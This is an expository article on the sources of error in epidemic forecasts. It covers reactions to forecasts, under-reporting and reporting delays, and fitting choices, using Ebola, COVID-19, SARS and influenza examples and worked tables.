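People react to forecasts as well as to deaths. A forecast of a severe epidemic may persuade a government to close schools, which may help make the epidemic smaller than forecast. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) explores this effect in an SIR model where the contact rate falls as the predicted peak rises. The model recalculates its forecast continuously as people respond.

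In Record and Pershing's model, the peak was about 8 per cent lower when people reacted quickly to current infections than when they did not react. It was about 12 per cent lower when they reacted to the forecast peak, because they started sooner. Record and Pershing then introduced errors by multiplying the forecasts by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Forecasts that were too high lowered the actual peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. If people reacted very slowly, the forecast made almost no difference. The percentages depend on the parameters Record and Pershing chose, and they did not test the model on a real epidemic.

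A forecast can become less accurate when people respond to it. Suppose 10,000 people would fall ill if nobody published a forecast, and for every 1,000 predicted, people become cautious enough to prevent 400 cases.

| Forecast | Cases that follow | Forecast ÷ cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8,400 | 0.48 |
| 7,143 | 7,143 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 1.67 |

Suppose an outbreak would cause 10,000 cases if people ignored the forecast, but their reaction to it prevents four cases for every ten forecast. A forecast of 10,000 then leads to 6,000 cases, so an evaluator would record it as 67 per cent too high, even though it correctly describes what would have happened without it. Only a forecast of 7,143 would match the outcome, but it leads to 1,143 more cases than the forecast of 10,000. A forecast of 4,000 is still too low, but it misses by 4,400 cases instead of the 6,000 by which it would have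 missed if people had ignored it. This reaction raises the ratio of forecast to cases for every forecast, which makes overprediction look more common than it would if people ignored forecasts.

Record and Pershing raise the question of whether forecasters should exaggerate, as some people conclude, but don't endorse it. They point out that people gain or lose trust over a series of forecasts. In the example, fewer than 400 cases would be prevented per 1,000 predicted once people had learned to discount the forecasts.

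Scoring a forecast that may have changed the course of an outbreak requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had published it, which nobody can observe. This makes it easy for forecasters to excuse a forecast that was far too high by saying that it prevented the disaster. One check is whether the forecast was published before transmission slowed. Chowell and colleagues (2017) think that the dire early Ebola estimates probably prompted the large international response, but the CDC's warning came after the epidemic had peaked in Liberia.

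Forecasters can help others test whether a forecast reduced transmission by prompting people to act if they publish the assumed path of Rt along with the predicted case counts. If cases fall short because Rt dropped, evaluators can check whether it dropped before or after the forecast appeared, and whether it also dropped in places where the forecast attracted little attention. If Rt followed the assumed path and cases still fell short, the error lies elsewhere in the model or in the data. Short-range forecasts are largely unaffected by such responses, because people need time to hear a warning and act on it, and most cases in the next week or two come from infections that have already happened or soon will.

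## Missed cases, reporting delays and fitting errors

Forecasters work from case counts, but health workers miss some infections, report others late and count some people who turn out to have a different disease. A forecast can therefore be far too high or too low even when transmission goes exactly as the model assumes. The way a modeller fits the counts can also add errors or hide how large the errors are.

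### Constant ascertainment

Suppose health workers detect the same share ρ of infections throughout an outbreak. Then

ln(reported cases) = ln ρ + ln(infections)

Since ln ρ is constant, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections. A forecaster who fits the early counts without knowing ρ still gets the right doubling time and, for the next few weeks, roughly the right number of reported cases.

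Missed cases make forecasts too high later in the epidemic, because the forecaster overestimates how many people are still susceptible. Take a city of a million people with R0 = 2, where health workers detect one infection in five and have reported 100,000 cases. A forecaster who treats these as all the infections puts the susceptible share at 0.9 and Rt at 1.8, and so expects cases to keep rising steeply. In fact, 500,000 people have been infected, Rt is 1 and the epidemic is at its peak. The SIR model gives a final size of 80 per cent, so the forecaster expects 800,000 reported cases in total, but the city reports 160,000. The forecast is too high by a factor of 1/ρ, or five. When cases start to fall, the forecaster will probably attribute the decline to a control measure rather than to immunity.

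Early case counts contain almost no information about ρ, the fraction of infections that are reported. An outbreak that starts with ten infections, one in five of them reported, produces the same early curve as one that starts with twenty, one in ten of them reported. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, fitted transmission models to the West African Ebola reports. They first tried to estimate ρ as well, but according to their 2014 preprint the fit was equally good whatever value they chose, so they fixed ρ at 0.2.

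Forecasters therefore need outside evidence, such as antibody surveys or deaths. Estimates from deaths, like the earlier one for Congo, depend heavily on the assumed fatality rate. In *How Many Veteran COVID‐19 Cases Were There during the Pandemic?*, Widanagamaachchi, Callahan and colleagues (2026) used deaths to estimate cases among about nine million Americans enrolled in the veterans' health system, who had 761,132 documented cases. They counted excess influenza and pneumonia deaths as probable COVID-19 deaths and tried several fatality rates.

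| Assumed deaths per 10,000 infections | Estimated symptomatic cases | Estimated ÷ documented |
|---|---|---|
| 65 throughout | 8.0 million | 10.5 |
| 55 throughout | 9.4 million | 12.4 |
| 80 in the first wave, falling to 20 | 12.8 million | 16.8 |
| Falling by wave and adjusted for age | 4.2 million | 5.5 |

Two of these estimates exceed the number of veterans. Veterans are older than other Americans and more likely to die if infected, so each death represents fewer infections than the general rates imply. When Widanagamaachchi and colleagues also took excess deaths from all causes into account, the age-adjusted estimate rose to 6.4 million, or 8.4 times the documented number. Documented cases equal 8 per cent of the number of veterans and the two age-adjusted estimates equal 46 and 71 per cent, though some people probably caught the virus more than once. Starting from either estimate instead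 of the documented count would greatly change any forecast of how much further the virus could spread.

### Rising and falling ascertainment

The ratio of estimated to documented cases among veterans also varied over time, which Widanagamaachchi and colleagues attribute partly to uneven availability of tests. Such changes distort the growth rate of reported cases. If infections grow at rate r and the share of infections that are reported grows at rate g, reported cases grow at r + g. The table shows what happens when infections double every 30 days and a forecaster extrapolates the reported counts.

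| Share of infections detected | Doubling time of reported cases | Forecast growth over 60 days | True growth over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 30 days | 15 days | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Rises by half every 30 days | 19 days | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| Constant | 30 days | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Falls by a quarter every 30 days | 51 days | 2.3-fold | 4-fold |
| Halves every 30 days | No growth | None | 4-fold |

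If the share of infections detected doubles while infections double, the forecast is four times too high after 60 days. The reproduction number is also too high. With a mean generation interval of 10 days, the SIR formula gives 1.46 instead of 1.23, which raises the projected final size from 35 to 56 per cent of the population.

The forecast of *reported* cases may be accurate for a while. If health workers detect 20 per cent of infections today, and both infections and the share detected double every 30 days, they will detect 80 per cent in two months and reported cases will have grown 16-fold, as forecast. The share detected cannot double again in the third month, because it would reach 160 per cent. Once detection stops improving, the doubling time of reported cases rises from 15 days to 30, though transmission has not changed. A forecaster may then mistake the limit of the testing programme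 for a successful intervention, or for the sub-exponential growth described in the previous section.

The share of cases that are detected often rises early in an outbreak, as health workers learn what to look for and laboratories receive their first test kits. This rise is therefore a plausible cause of overprediction when long forecasts attract most attention.

Overwhelmed laboratories have the opposite effect. If a laboratory can test only 200 samples a day and half are positive, it will confirm 100 cases a day whether the true number is 150 or 1,500. A forecaster who takes the counts literally will conclude that Rt is 1 and predict too few cases. Such limits may partly explain why confirmed Ebola cases in Congo have stayed level since July 2026. Confirmed deaths have also been fairly level since August, but this is only weak evidence that the epidemic itself levelled off, because laboratories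 have to confirm the deaths too.

### Delays and nowcasting

Cases are reported late because patients wait before seeing a doctor, samples have to reach a laboratory and paperwork takes time. If health workers count cases by the day of the report, and the delay stays the same, the growth rate is right but the number of new cases is out of date. With a 10-day delay and a 20-day doubling time, there are 1.4 times as many new cases today as the latest reports show.

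Forecasters learn more about transmission from cases counted by the day symptoms began, but the counts for the latest days are always incomplete. In this invented example, cases grow by 20 per cent a week, and health workers report 40 per cent of them by the end of the week in which symptoms began, 75 per cent a week later and all of them after two weeks.

| Week symptoms began | Reported by the end of that week | One week later | Two weeks later | Nowcast |
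|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 48 | 90 | not yet known | 120 |
| 3 | 58 | not yet known | not yet known | 145 |

At the end of week 3, the latest figures for the three weeks are 100, 90 and 58. The outbreak is growing, but the figures fall because some cases from weeks 2 and 3 have not been reported yet. To nowcast, a forecaster arranges past reports by week of onset and by delay, as in the table. The completed weeks show what share of cases usually arrives within each delay. The forecaster then divides each incomplete count by its usual share, which gives 90 / 0.75 = 120 for week 2 and 58 / 0.4 = 145 for week 3.

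The shares vary from week to week, so the nowcast needs a range. If between 30 and 50 per cent of cases have usually arrived by the end of the first week, week 3 had between 116 and 193 cases. The forecaster should give the forecasting model this whole range, because the latest weeks influence a short forecast most. Extending the trends in this example by four weeks gives about 300 cases a week from the nowcast and about 20 from the uncorrected counts.

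A nowcast assumes that reporting is as fast as it used to be. If a new laboratory had opened in week 3 and let health workers report 60 per cent of cases immediately, they would have reported 86 cases. Dividing by the old share would then give 216, which is 50 per cent more than the true number. If a backlog cut the share to 20 per cent, the nowcast would be half the true number. When the laboratory clears the backlog, many old cases are reported together, and the nowcast can become too high.

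*Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a system in which every forecasting model includes a nowcasting step, because health authorities revise all the German indicators after publishing them. The nowcasts were convincing overall, though the Christmas break biased some of them upwards.

Infrequent reporting harms forecasts less than slow reporting, because a weekly total leaves out only how cases were spread over the seven days, while a delay leaves forecasters unsure whether cases are rising now. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* (Nouvellet, 2026) used an algorithm to estimate daily cases from weekly totals in 13 American states between March 2020 and February 2022. Forecasts based on these estimates were as good as forecasts based on the real daily counts.

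### Suspected and confirmed Ebola cases in 2026

In an Ebola outbreak, a suspected case is a person whose symptoms and history fit the disease, and a confirmed case is a person with a positive laboratory test. Suspected counts include people with malaria and other fevers, while confirmed counts leave out infected people who haven't been tested.

Suspected and confirmed case counts were very far apart at the start of the 2026 epidemic in Congo. McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) reported 516 suspected cases, including 131 deaths, as of 20 May. Laboratories had confirmed eight cases in Ituri province, from 13 samples.

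By 13 June the country had 782 confirmed cases, up from eight less than a month earlier, which means the count had doubled about every four days. With the 9.3-day generation interval of the CDC's West African model, the fixed-interval formula gives a reproduction number of about 5 for that growth rate, far above the 1.29 to 3.06 that the Epiforecasts group estimated for the outbreak. Most of the rise must have come from laboratories catching up with infections that had already happened. Exponential growth at that rate would have produced well over 100,000 confirmed cases by 14 July, when the actual count was 2,073.

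The number of suspected cases, by contrast, peaked at 1,077, and officials then revised it down. A suspected count can fall while an epidemic grows, because officials remove people who test negative and may move those who test positive to the confirmed count. A forecaster who extrapolated suspected cases up to the peak would have counted many false alarms as Ebola. One who started during the revision could have concluded that the epidemic was shrinking, even though Ebola was still spreading.

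A falling cumulative count is an obvious warning. Joining the two series is more dangerous, for example by using suspected cases for May and confirmed cases for June because each was the better count at the time. The join adds a sudden drop or jump unrelated to transmission, which distorts the fitted growth rate.

### Estimates of the true size of the 2026 outbreak

McCabe and colleagues used two methods to estimate the number of true cases in Congo on 20 May. Both gave about 400 to 900, though the team could not rule out more than 1,000.

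One method estimates cases from deaths. As a rough illustration, if a third of patients die, 131 deaths imply about 400 cases. But those patients fell ill perhaps 10 days before they died, on average. If cases double every two weeks, the outbreak has grown 1.6-fold in those 10 days, to about 650 cases. A fatality rate of 48 per cent, the share of confirmed patients who had died by August, would lower the estimate to about 450. The estimate also depends on how many of the 131 had Ebola and how many other deaths went unreported.

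The other method uses infected travellers. Uganda had confirmed two cases in people who had come from Ituri. Suppose, again for illustration, that one person in 2,500 crosses the border each day and that an infected traveller can be detected for 10 days. The chance that Ugandan doctors find any given case is then 10 in 2,500, or 0.4 per cent. Dividing the two detected cases by 0.4 per cent gives about 500 cases in Congo. With only two detected cases, chance alone gives a 95 per cent interval from about 60 to 1,800.

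The travel assumptions matter just as much. In a study described in Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak*, Younjung Kim, Christl Donnelly and Cathal Mills found from border records that 64.7 per cent of trips to Uganda from the two affected Congolese provinces lasted less than a day, and 90.6 per cent lasted a week or less. Most infected travellers would therefore be home before anyone in Uganda detected their infection. Assuming that travellers stay one day instead of 10 raises the illustrative estimate of the outbreak's size from 500 to 5,000.

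Kim and Donnelly also learned that the confirmed patients had gone to Uganda for medical care, whereas the usual method assumes that infection does not affect travel. If sick people are ten times as likely to cross the border, the estimate falls back to 500. The agreement between the two methods used in May is somewhat reassuring, but it could be partly luck if two large omissions pushed the travel estimate in opposite directions.

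In June, ECDC collected other estimates of the ratio of infections to reported cases. For 16 May, the Imperial team estimated 1.2 to 2.4, and the American-led Epistorm group estimated 1.16, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.4 to 2.7. For 13 June, Epiforecasts estimated 3.0 to 10.2. The higher June ratio does not necessarily mean that detection got worse. Laboratories had confirmed only a handful of cases by mid-May, so the May ratios must compare infections with a count that included suspected cases, while the June ratio uses confirmed cases only. A ratio as low as 0.4 is possible only if many of the reported cases were not Ebola.

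Epiforecasts fitted one model to suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in Congo together with exported cases and deaths in Uganda. This should be more reliable than using one faulty series, but the model's estimate of the fatality rate ranged from 28 to 61 per cent, so the number of infections implied by a given number of deaths also varied about twofold. ECDC warned that many combinations of parameter values fitted the available data, so very different projections could all be consistent with it.

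An error in the starting number of cases changes the forecast by a constant factor, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds. As long as susceptible people remain plentiful, a forecast that starts from 900 cases instead of 400 is 2.25 times as high at every horizon.

### Multiplying a forecast up for missed cases

A forecaster who estimates that surveillance finds only a fraction ρ of infections may multiply the forecast by 1/ρ. This is reasonable for planning hospital beds, but nobody can check the result against reported cases. The CDC's factor of 2.5 raised its forecast for West Africa from 550,000 cases to 1.4 million.

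| Projection for Liberia and Sierra Leone | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 550,000 reported cases | 19,000 reported cases | 29 |
| 1.4 million, including unreported cases | 19,000 reported cases | 74 |
| 1.4 million, including unreported cases | 19,000 × 2.5 = 47,500 | 29 |

The comparison in the middle row is a mistake that makes an already large overprediction look two and a half times as large. Critics can easily make it. *Faulty Modeling Studies Led to Overstated Predictions of Ebola Outbreak* (2015), a University of Michigan press release published by Infection Control Today, gives the forecast of 1.4 million cases directly after WHO's count of 24,842, without mentioning that only the forecast includes unreported cases.

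The same mistake can hide an overprediction of infections. If health workers detect 40 per cent of infections when the forecast is made and 60 per cent on the target date, a model that predicts infections perfectly but keeps ρ at 40 per cent will forecast too few reported cases, and the actual count will be 50 per cent higher. With the same ρ, a model that overpredicts infections by 50 per cent will forecast reported cases correctly. Evaluators can separate errors in predicted infections from errors in ρ only if forecasters publish the ρ they assumed for the target date as well as for the day of the forecast.

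### Fitting a model to cumulative counts

Many forecasts of the West African epidemic came from models fitted to cumulative counts. A cumulative curve is smooth and never falls, so a simple model passes close to nearly every point. King and colleagues argue that this close fit is misleading.

Let εᵢ be the reporting error in week i, the difference between the number of cases health workers recorded and the number they should have recorded. After t weeks, the error in the cumulative count is ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ. If health workers record 30 cases too many in week 3, the error adds 30 to the total in that week and every later week. When weekly errors are independent and have the same variance, the cumulative errors in weeks 9 and 10 have a correlation of √(9/10), or about 0.95. Least squares and the usual likelihood methods treat the cumulative errors as independent, so the fit counts the same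 evidence many times and the calculated uncertainty is too small.

King and colleagues measured the effect on simulated outbreaks with known parameters. They used a stochastic SEIR model, which includes a stage for people who are incubating the disease and lets chance affect transmission. R0 was 1.4, one case in five was reported, and each outbreak began with 10 infected people in a population the size of Guinea's. At each of three levels of reporting noise, they generated 500 data sets, each covering 39 weeks. For a week with 100 expected reports, the standard deviation was 10 at the lowest noise level, 46 at the middle level and 71 at the highest.

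They then fitted a deterministic version of the model, which gives a single smooth curve, to the weekly counts and to the cumulative counts. On average, both fits gave about the right R0. But the cumulative fits greatly underestimated the reporting noise, and their 99 per cent confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25 per cent of the time. Fitting by ordinary least squares also produced confidence intervals that were too narrow.

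King and colleagues also fitted the models to Ebola reports up to 1 October 2014. The table gives R0 with 95 per cent intervals.

| Country | Stochastic model, weekly counts | Deterministic model, cumulative counts |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.2 (1.1–1.3) | 1.2 (1.2–1.24) |
| Liberia | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) |
| Sierra Leone | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) | 1.3 (1.25–1.31) |

A health minister shown only the narrower intervals from cumulative counts would think the forecast was much more certain than it was. The model's incubation and infectious periods add up to a mean generation interval of about 18 days. With that value in the fixed-interval formula, the two ends of Liberia's weekly-count interval give 12-week forecasts that differ by a factor of 3.2, while the ends of the cumulative-count interval give forecasts that differ by a factor of 1.6.

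The choice of data affected R0 estimates more than the choice of model. Deterministic and stochastic models fitted to the same weekly counts gave almost identical intervals for R0. But the deterministic model leaves out chance events in transmission, so its prediction interval widens too slowly as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Chretien and colleagues found the same pattern in their review of West African modelling, which included 16 country estimates of R0 with 95 per cent intervals. The median interval was about 85 per cent narrower for the 11 models fitted to cumulative counts than for the five fitted to weekly or similar counts. Data type may not explain the whole gap, because the 16 models came from only a few publications and differed in other ways. In the table above, where the countries and data are the same, the reduction is 60 to 80 per cent.

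In the press release, Aaron King blames methods such as cumulative fitting for the overstated Ebola forecasts and says, "Not only are you wrong, you are very sure that you are right." The simulations support his point about overconfidence, but none of this evidence shows that cumulative fitting makes forecasts too high. The simulations show little bias in R0 in either direction, though they cover only the early phase of outbreaks in which transmission never slowed.

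When transmission slows, cumulative counts probably do push forecasts upwards. If weekly cases run 100, 200, 400, 300 and 200, the peak in the third week is clear. The cumulative counts are 100, 300, 700, 1,000 and 1,200, which still looks like growth. An exponential curve fitted to these totals would keep climbing for weeks after weekly cases had started to fall.

King and colleagues recommend fitting stochastic models to weekly counts, then simulating from the fitted model to see whether the results resemble the data. Their own simulated outbreaks for Guinea and Liberia varied more from week to week than the reported counts did, so the simple SEIR model was probably wrong for those countries. They suspected that the virus was spreading in local clusters, which the model ignored. Fitting to cumulative counts would have hidden this mismatch.

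### Counts that vary more than a model assumes

Models fitted to weekly or daily counts can still understate uncertainty. Many tools for estimating Rt, including the widely used software package EpiEstim, assume that daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Superspreading and irregular reporting usually make real counts vary more than this, which is called overdispersion.

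Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, work out how much this matters. The model sets expected cases on day t at R × Λₜ, where Λₜ is a weighted sum of recent cases. The best estimate of R over a window of days is total cases divided by the total of Λₜ. Under the Poisson assumption, its standard error is

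R / √(total cases in the window)

This formula does not account for how erratic the daily counts were, so with enough cases the interval becomes very narrow even if the counts swing widely. If the variance is φ times the mean, with φ greater than 1, the true standard error is √φ times what the formula gives, and a nominal 90 per cent interval covers the true R less than 90 per cent of the time.

| Variance ÷ mean (φ) | Coverage of a 90% interval | Coverage of a 95% interval |
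|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 89% |
| 4 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 50% | 58% |
| 10 | 40% | 46% |

Němcová and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 simulated outbreaks for each combination of R (1.5 or 2.5) and φ (1.5 or 6). They kept R constant and gave the software the right serial interval (the time between the onset of symptoms in one case and in the next), so that only the Poisson assumption was wrong. With R = 1.5 and φ = 1.5, the 90 per cent intervals covered the true value 82 per cent of the time, as the formula predicts. Coverage was much lower when φ was 6.

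Ignoring overdispersion makes the interval for R too narrow, and the error grows when R is used to forecast several generations ahead. Suppose 400 cases in a week give an estimate of R = 1.5. The Poisson interval is 1.35 to 1.65, which implies that cases will grow between 3.3-fold and 7.4-fold over four generations. If the variance of the counts is six times their mean (φ = 6), the interval should be 1.14 to 1.86, and the growth between 1.7-fold and 12-fold. If cases then only doubled, the first forecast would look like a clear overprediction, although the outcome is within the range of the second.

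Modellers can correct the standard error by estimating φ from how far the counts scatter around the fitted values. This correction does not provide a full probability distribution, so forecasters cannot use it to simulate future cases. For simulations, they can use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the additional variance. One version of it also changes the estimate of R, because it gives quiet and busy days equal weight, while the Poisson estimate depends mostly on busy days.

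Even with the correct amount of noise, prediction intervals can be too narrow if they leave out uncertainty about the model. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) uses an SIR model with an extra parameter, the order, that adds memory of the epidemic's past. Early counts cannot determine the order. In simulations with overdispersed counts, 90 per cent prediction intervals from a single fitted model contained only 50 to 60 per cent of daily counts, even though the model had been given the correct amount of noise. Intervals from an ensemble contained 87 to 88 per cent.

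The ensemble did not always make the forecast reliable. In simulations with Poisson counts and a peak on day 95, its 90 per cent intervals contained 91 per cent of daily counts with 80 days of data, but only 67 per cent with 60 days.

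## How accuracy changes as observations accumulate

Forecasters usually fit a model to the counts so far, publish a forecast, compare it with new counts, then refit the model and forecast again. Statisticians call this sequential forecasting. In the review of West African Ebola forecasts described earlier, the average error of new forecasts fell by 14 per cent with each week of the epidemic. That figure combines many different models. Studies that follow a single model through an outbreak give less regular results, and some forecasts got worse as data came in.

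### Updating a forecast

A particle filter is one way to update a forecast. Each particle is a simulated epidemic with its own assumptions about how fast the disease spreads, and the filter gives more weight to particles that have predicted case counts well.

Suppose there are 100 cases this week, and a forecaster runs three simulated epidemics, called particles, in which cases grow at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 per week. Each particle starts with a weight of one third. They predict 111, 135 and 165 cases for next week, and health workers then report 120. The particle filter multiplies each weight by the probability of 120 reported cases under that particle, then rescales the weights to add up to 100 per cent. This example assumes that reported counts typically differ from the trend by about 30 per cent.

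| Latest count | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.5 | Average forecast for week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 930 |
| Week 1: 120 | 39% | 38% | 23% | 770 |
| Week 2: 160 | 40% | 53% | 7% | 540 |
| Week 3: 210 | 23% | 77% | 0.5% | 520 |

For week 6, the three particles predict 182, 605 and 2,009 cases. At the start, the fastest particle has a third of the weight but contributes more than 70 per cent of the average forecast. The average forecast then drops, mainly because three weeks of counts rule that particle out.

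Ong, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Real-Time Epidemic Monitoring and Forecasting of H1N1-2009 Using Influenza-Like Illness*, used a full version of this method to forecast pandemic influenza in Singapore. Their algorithm had six steps:

1. Draw 10,000 particles at random from plausible ranges. Each has its own infection rate, incubation period and other parameters, and its own numbers of susceptible, incubating, infectious and recovered people.
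2. Simulate every particle forward by one day, letting chance decide how many people catch the virus.
3. Weight each particle by the probability it gives to the number of influenza-like illnesses that clinics reported that day.
4. Draw 10,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that good particles multiply and bad ones disappear.
5. Shift the new particles' values slightly at random.
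6. Return to step 2 for the next day's count. To forecast, keep simulating after the last count without changing the weights.

Without the fifth step, nearly all the particles would soon be copies of a few that fit the early data well, and the filter could not track changes in the epidemic.

### The ideal case

How quickly should forecasts improve? The best case is an outbreak that grows at a constant rate, with health workers detecting a constant share of cases. The logarithms of the weekly counts then lie along a straight line, apart from random noise with standard deviation s. If a forecaster fits a line to n weekly counts, the standard error of the growth rate is

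s × √(12 / (n³ − n))

The error shrinks quickly because each extra week adds a count and also lengthens the period over which the forecaster measures growth. Twice as many weeks make the growth rate nearly three times as precise. To find the 95 per cent range for a forecast eight weeks ahead, multiply the standard error by 8 and by 1.96, then take the exponential. With s = 0.3, which again means that counts are typically about 30 per cent off the trend, the results are:

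| Weeks of data | Standard error of weekly growth rate | 95% range eight weeks ahead | Mean forecast ÷ median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.134 | 8.2 times higher or lower | 1.78 |
| 6 | 0.072 | 3.1 times | 1.18 |
| 8 | 0.046 | 2.1 times | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.025 | 1.5 times | 1.02 |

If the median forecast is 1,000 cases, the range runs from about 120 to 8,200 after four weeks of data and from about 480 to 2,100 after eight. These ranges include only the uncertainty about growth. Adding the uncertainty about the current number of cases widens the range to a factor of about 12 above or below the median after four weeks and 3 after eight. If the forecaster has to estimate s from the same four counts, the multiplier of 1.96 becomes 4.3, and the growth-rate uncertainty alone gives a factor of about 100.

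The last column shows how much overprediction comes from averaging forecasts when, as in the earlier example, over- and underestimates of the growth rate are equally common. The mean forecast is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the forecast. After four weeks of data, the mean of many simulations is 78 per cent above the median, and the actual count will be lower than the mean about 70 per cent of the time. After 12 weeks, the mean and median are practically equal. Forecasters who publish the mean would therefore tend to overpredict early in an outbreak, and less so later, even if they all used the right model. Publishing the median avoids this, although the mean is better for estimating average demand for beds over many outbreaks.

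### Three quantities that early counts cannot separate

In real outbreaks, a precise growth rate still leaves the final size almost unknown. Let M be the number of people at risk, which may be far smaller than the population if the virus stays in certain villages or social groups. Let ρ be the ascertainment. If health workers have reported C cases so far, about C/ρ people have been infected, so

Rt = R0 × (1 − C / (ρM))

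Ascertainment and the population at risk appear only as the product ρM, so case counts alone cannot separate them in this model. The product has almost no effect on the growth rate until C is a noticeable share of it. Suppose R0 is 1.5, people are infectious for 10 days on average, and there have been 300 reported cases. Cases are growing by 4.55 per cent a day if ρM is 10,000 and by 5 per cent if it is a million. The weekly growth rates differ by about 0.03, which is less than the standard error from eight weeks of data in the table above. But the epidemic will end with about 5,800 reported cases if ρM is 10,000 and 583,000 if it is a million.

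*Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (Eisenberg, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2015) shows this problem in real data. The model had a factor k that combined the share of the population at risk with the share of cases reported. For each country, the researchers sampled 1,000 sets of values for k and for the durations and relative infectiousness of the disease's stages. For each set, they fitted only a transmission rate and a fatality rate to the counts up to 1 October 2014. Values of k from 0.001 to 1 fitted about equally well. Liberia had 4.3 million inhabitants, so the maximum number of cases it could ever report ranged from 4,300 to 4.3 million.

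The single best-fitting curve still did well. It forecast that cases would level off in Liberia and keep growing in Sierra Leone, and it stayed close to the October counts, though less so to the November counts. But the model included no new interventions or changes in behaviour. It could produce a slowdown by making the population at risk small, whatever the actual cause. A forecaster looking at all the curves that fit well in early October would have had little reason to trust that one.

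R0 is also hard to determine, because the growth rate depends on both R0 and how quickly each case infects others. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, estimated a mean R0 of 0.99 for Sierra Leone in late September, which on its own implies the epidemic was about to shrink. But they also estimated that people were infectious for only 2.9 days, so the daily transmission rate was the highest of the three countries, and cases were still rising.

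The ambiguity mostly goes away after the turning point, when new cases stop increasing. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* fitted growth curves to the 2015–16 Zika epidemic in Brazil, and its projections of the final size settled only when the data extended slightly beyond that point. Hsieh and Cheng (2006), in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, fitted growth curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. With data up to 25 May, a Richards curve fitted to the second phase put the cumulative total, including cases from the first phase, at 223, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271 (241 to 302), and by 6 June it was 249 (247 to 250). The first range just missed the value on which the estimates settled. Hsieh and Cheng could not identify the turning point of 24 May until 31 May.

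### When old data mislead

The ideal case also assumes that growth is constant. If growth is slowing, a line fitted to the last n weeks gives the growth rate in the middle of that period, which is (n − 1)/2 weeks out of date. Suppose the weekly growth rate falls by 0.02 every week, so that an epidemic that began by doubling every two weeks peaks after about four months. The forecaster then has to balance two errors, because a longer fitting period reduces random error but increases the error from using old data.

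| Weeks of data used | Random error | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.030 | 0.137 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.113 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.151 |

The combined error is smallest with seven weeks of data. After that, each extra week makes the estimate worse. Old data always bias it upwards while growth is slowing, so the forecasts become reliably too high. Even a forecaster who knew today's growth rate exactly would overpredict by a factor of e^0.64, or 1.9, by holding it constant for eight weeks. Using the 12-week estimate instead would overpredict by a factor of 4.6, with a misleadingly narrow range around the forecast.

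Forecasters can drop old data, give it less weight, or use a model whose transmission rate can change over time. All three methods make forecasts respond faster to a real slowdown, but also to a false one, such as a drop in reported cases during a week when a laboratory closed.

### Weekly Ebola forecasts in 2014

Shaman and colleagues forecast the West African epidemic every week, up to six weeks ahead. They ran 300 simulations at a time and updated them with an ensemble adjustment Kalman filter. This filter moves all the simulations towards each new count rather than reweighting them, and it moves them further when they differ more from one another. It also adjusts unobserved quantities, such as R0, according to how they vary with case numbers across the simulations. If the simulations become too similar, new data have little effect on them, so Shaman and colleagues artificially widened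 their spread after every update.

For Liberia, the "no change" forecasts, which assumed that control measures would stay as effective as they were, were too high in all 21 comparisons with later counts. The forecast for 28 September was 109 per cent too high when made on 17 August and 8 per cent too high when made on 21 September. The horizon also shrank from six weeks to one between those dates, so the smaller error doesn't by itself show that the forecasts improved as data accumulated, and the errors show a different pattern when sorted by horizon.

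| Forecast made on | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August | +2% | +8% | +22% | +37% |
| 24 August | +5% | +17% | +28% | +50% |
| 31 August | +9% | +17% | +34% | +65% |
| 7 September | +4% | +13% | +32% | |
| 14 September | +5% | +19% | | |
| 21 September | +8% | | | |

The forecasts did not improve at any fixed horizon as observations accumulated, and at four weeks they got worse. The errors were measured on cumulative counts, so the errors in new cases were even larger.

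As the epidemic slowed, the filter's estimate of Liberia's R0 fell by 56 per cent between 17 August and 28 September. But Shaman and colleagues had fitted the filter to cumulative counts to get smoother estimates, which react more slowly. Each forecast then assumed transmission would stay near its latest estimated value, while actual transmission kept falling. Shaman and colleagues suspected that late reporting was the main cause. Late reports eventually arrive, however, and Liberia had reported only about 8,000 cases by the end of December, so much of the slowdown must have been real.

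In Guinea, forecasts sometimes got worse as data accumulated. The forecast for 28 September was 1.5 per cent too high when made on 17 August and 281 per cent too high when made two weeks later. By mid-September it was again within 5 per cent of the actual figure. The forecasts for Sierra Leone were mostly close, and those made from 24 August onwards for 28 September were between 3 per cent too low and 12 per cent too high.

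Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, examined a longer series from Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes the capital. They refitted their model every week, and its transmission rate drifted at random from day to day, so the model could follow the epidemic closely. The estimated reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August 2014 to 0.3 in February 2015.

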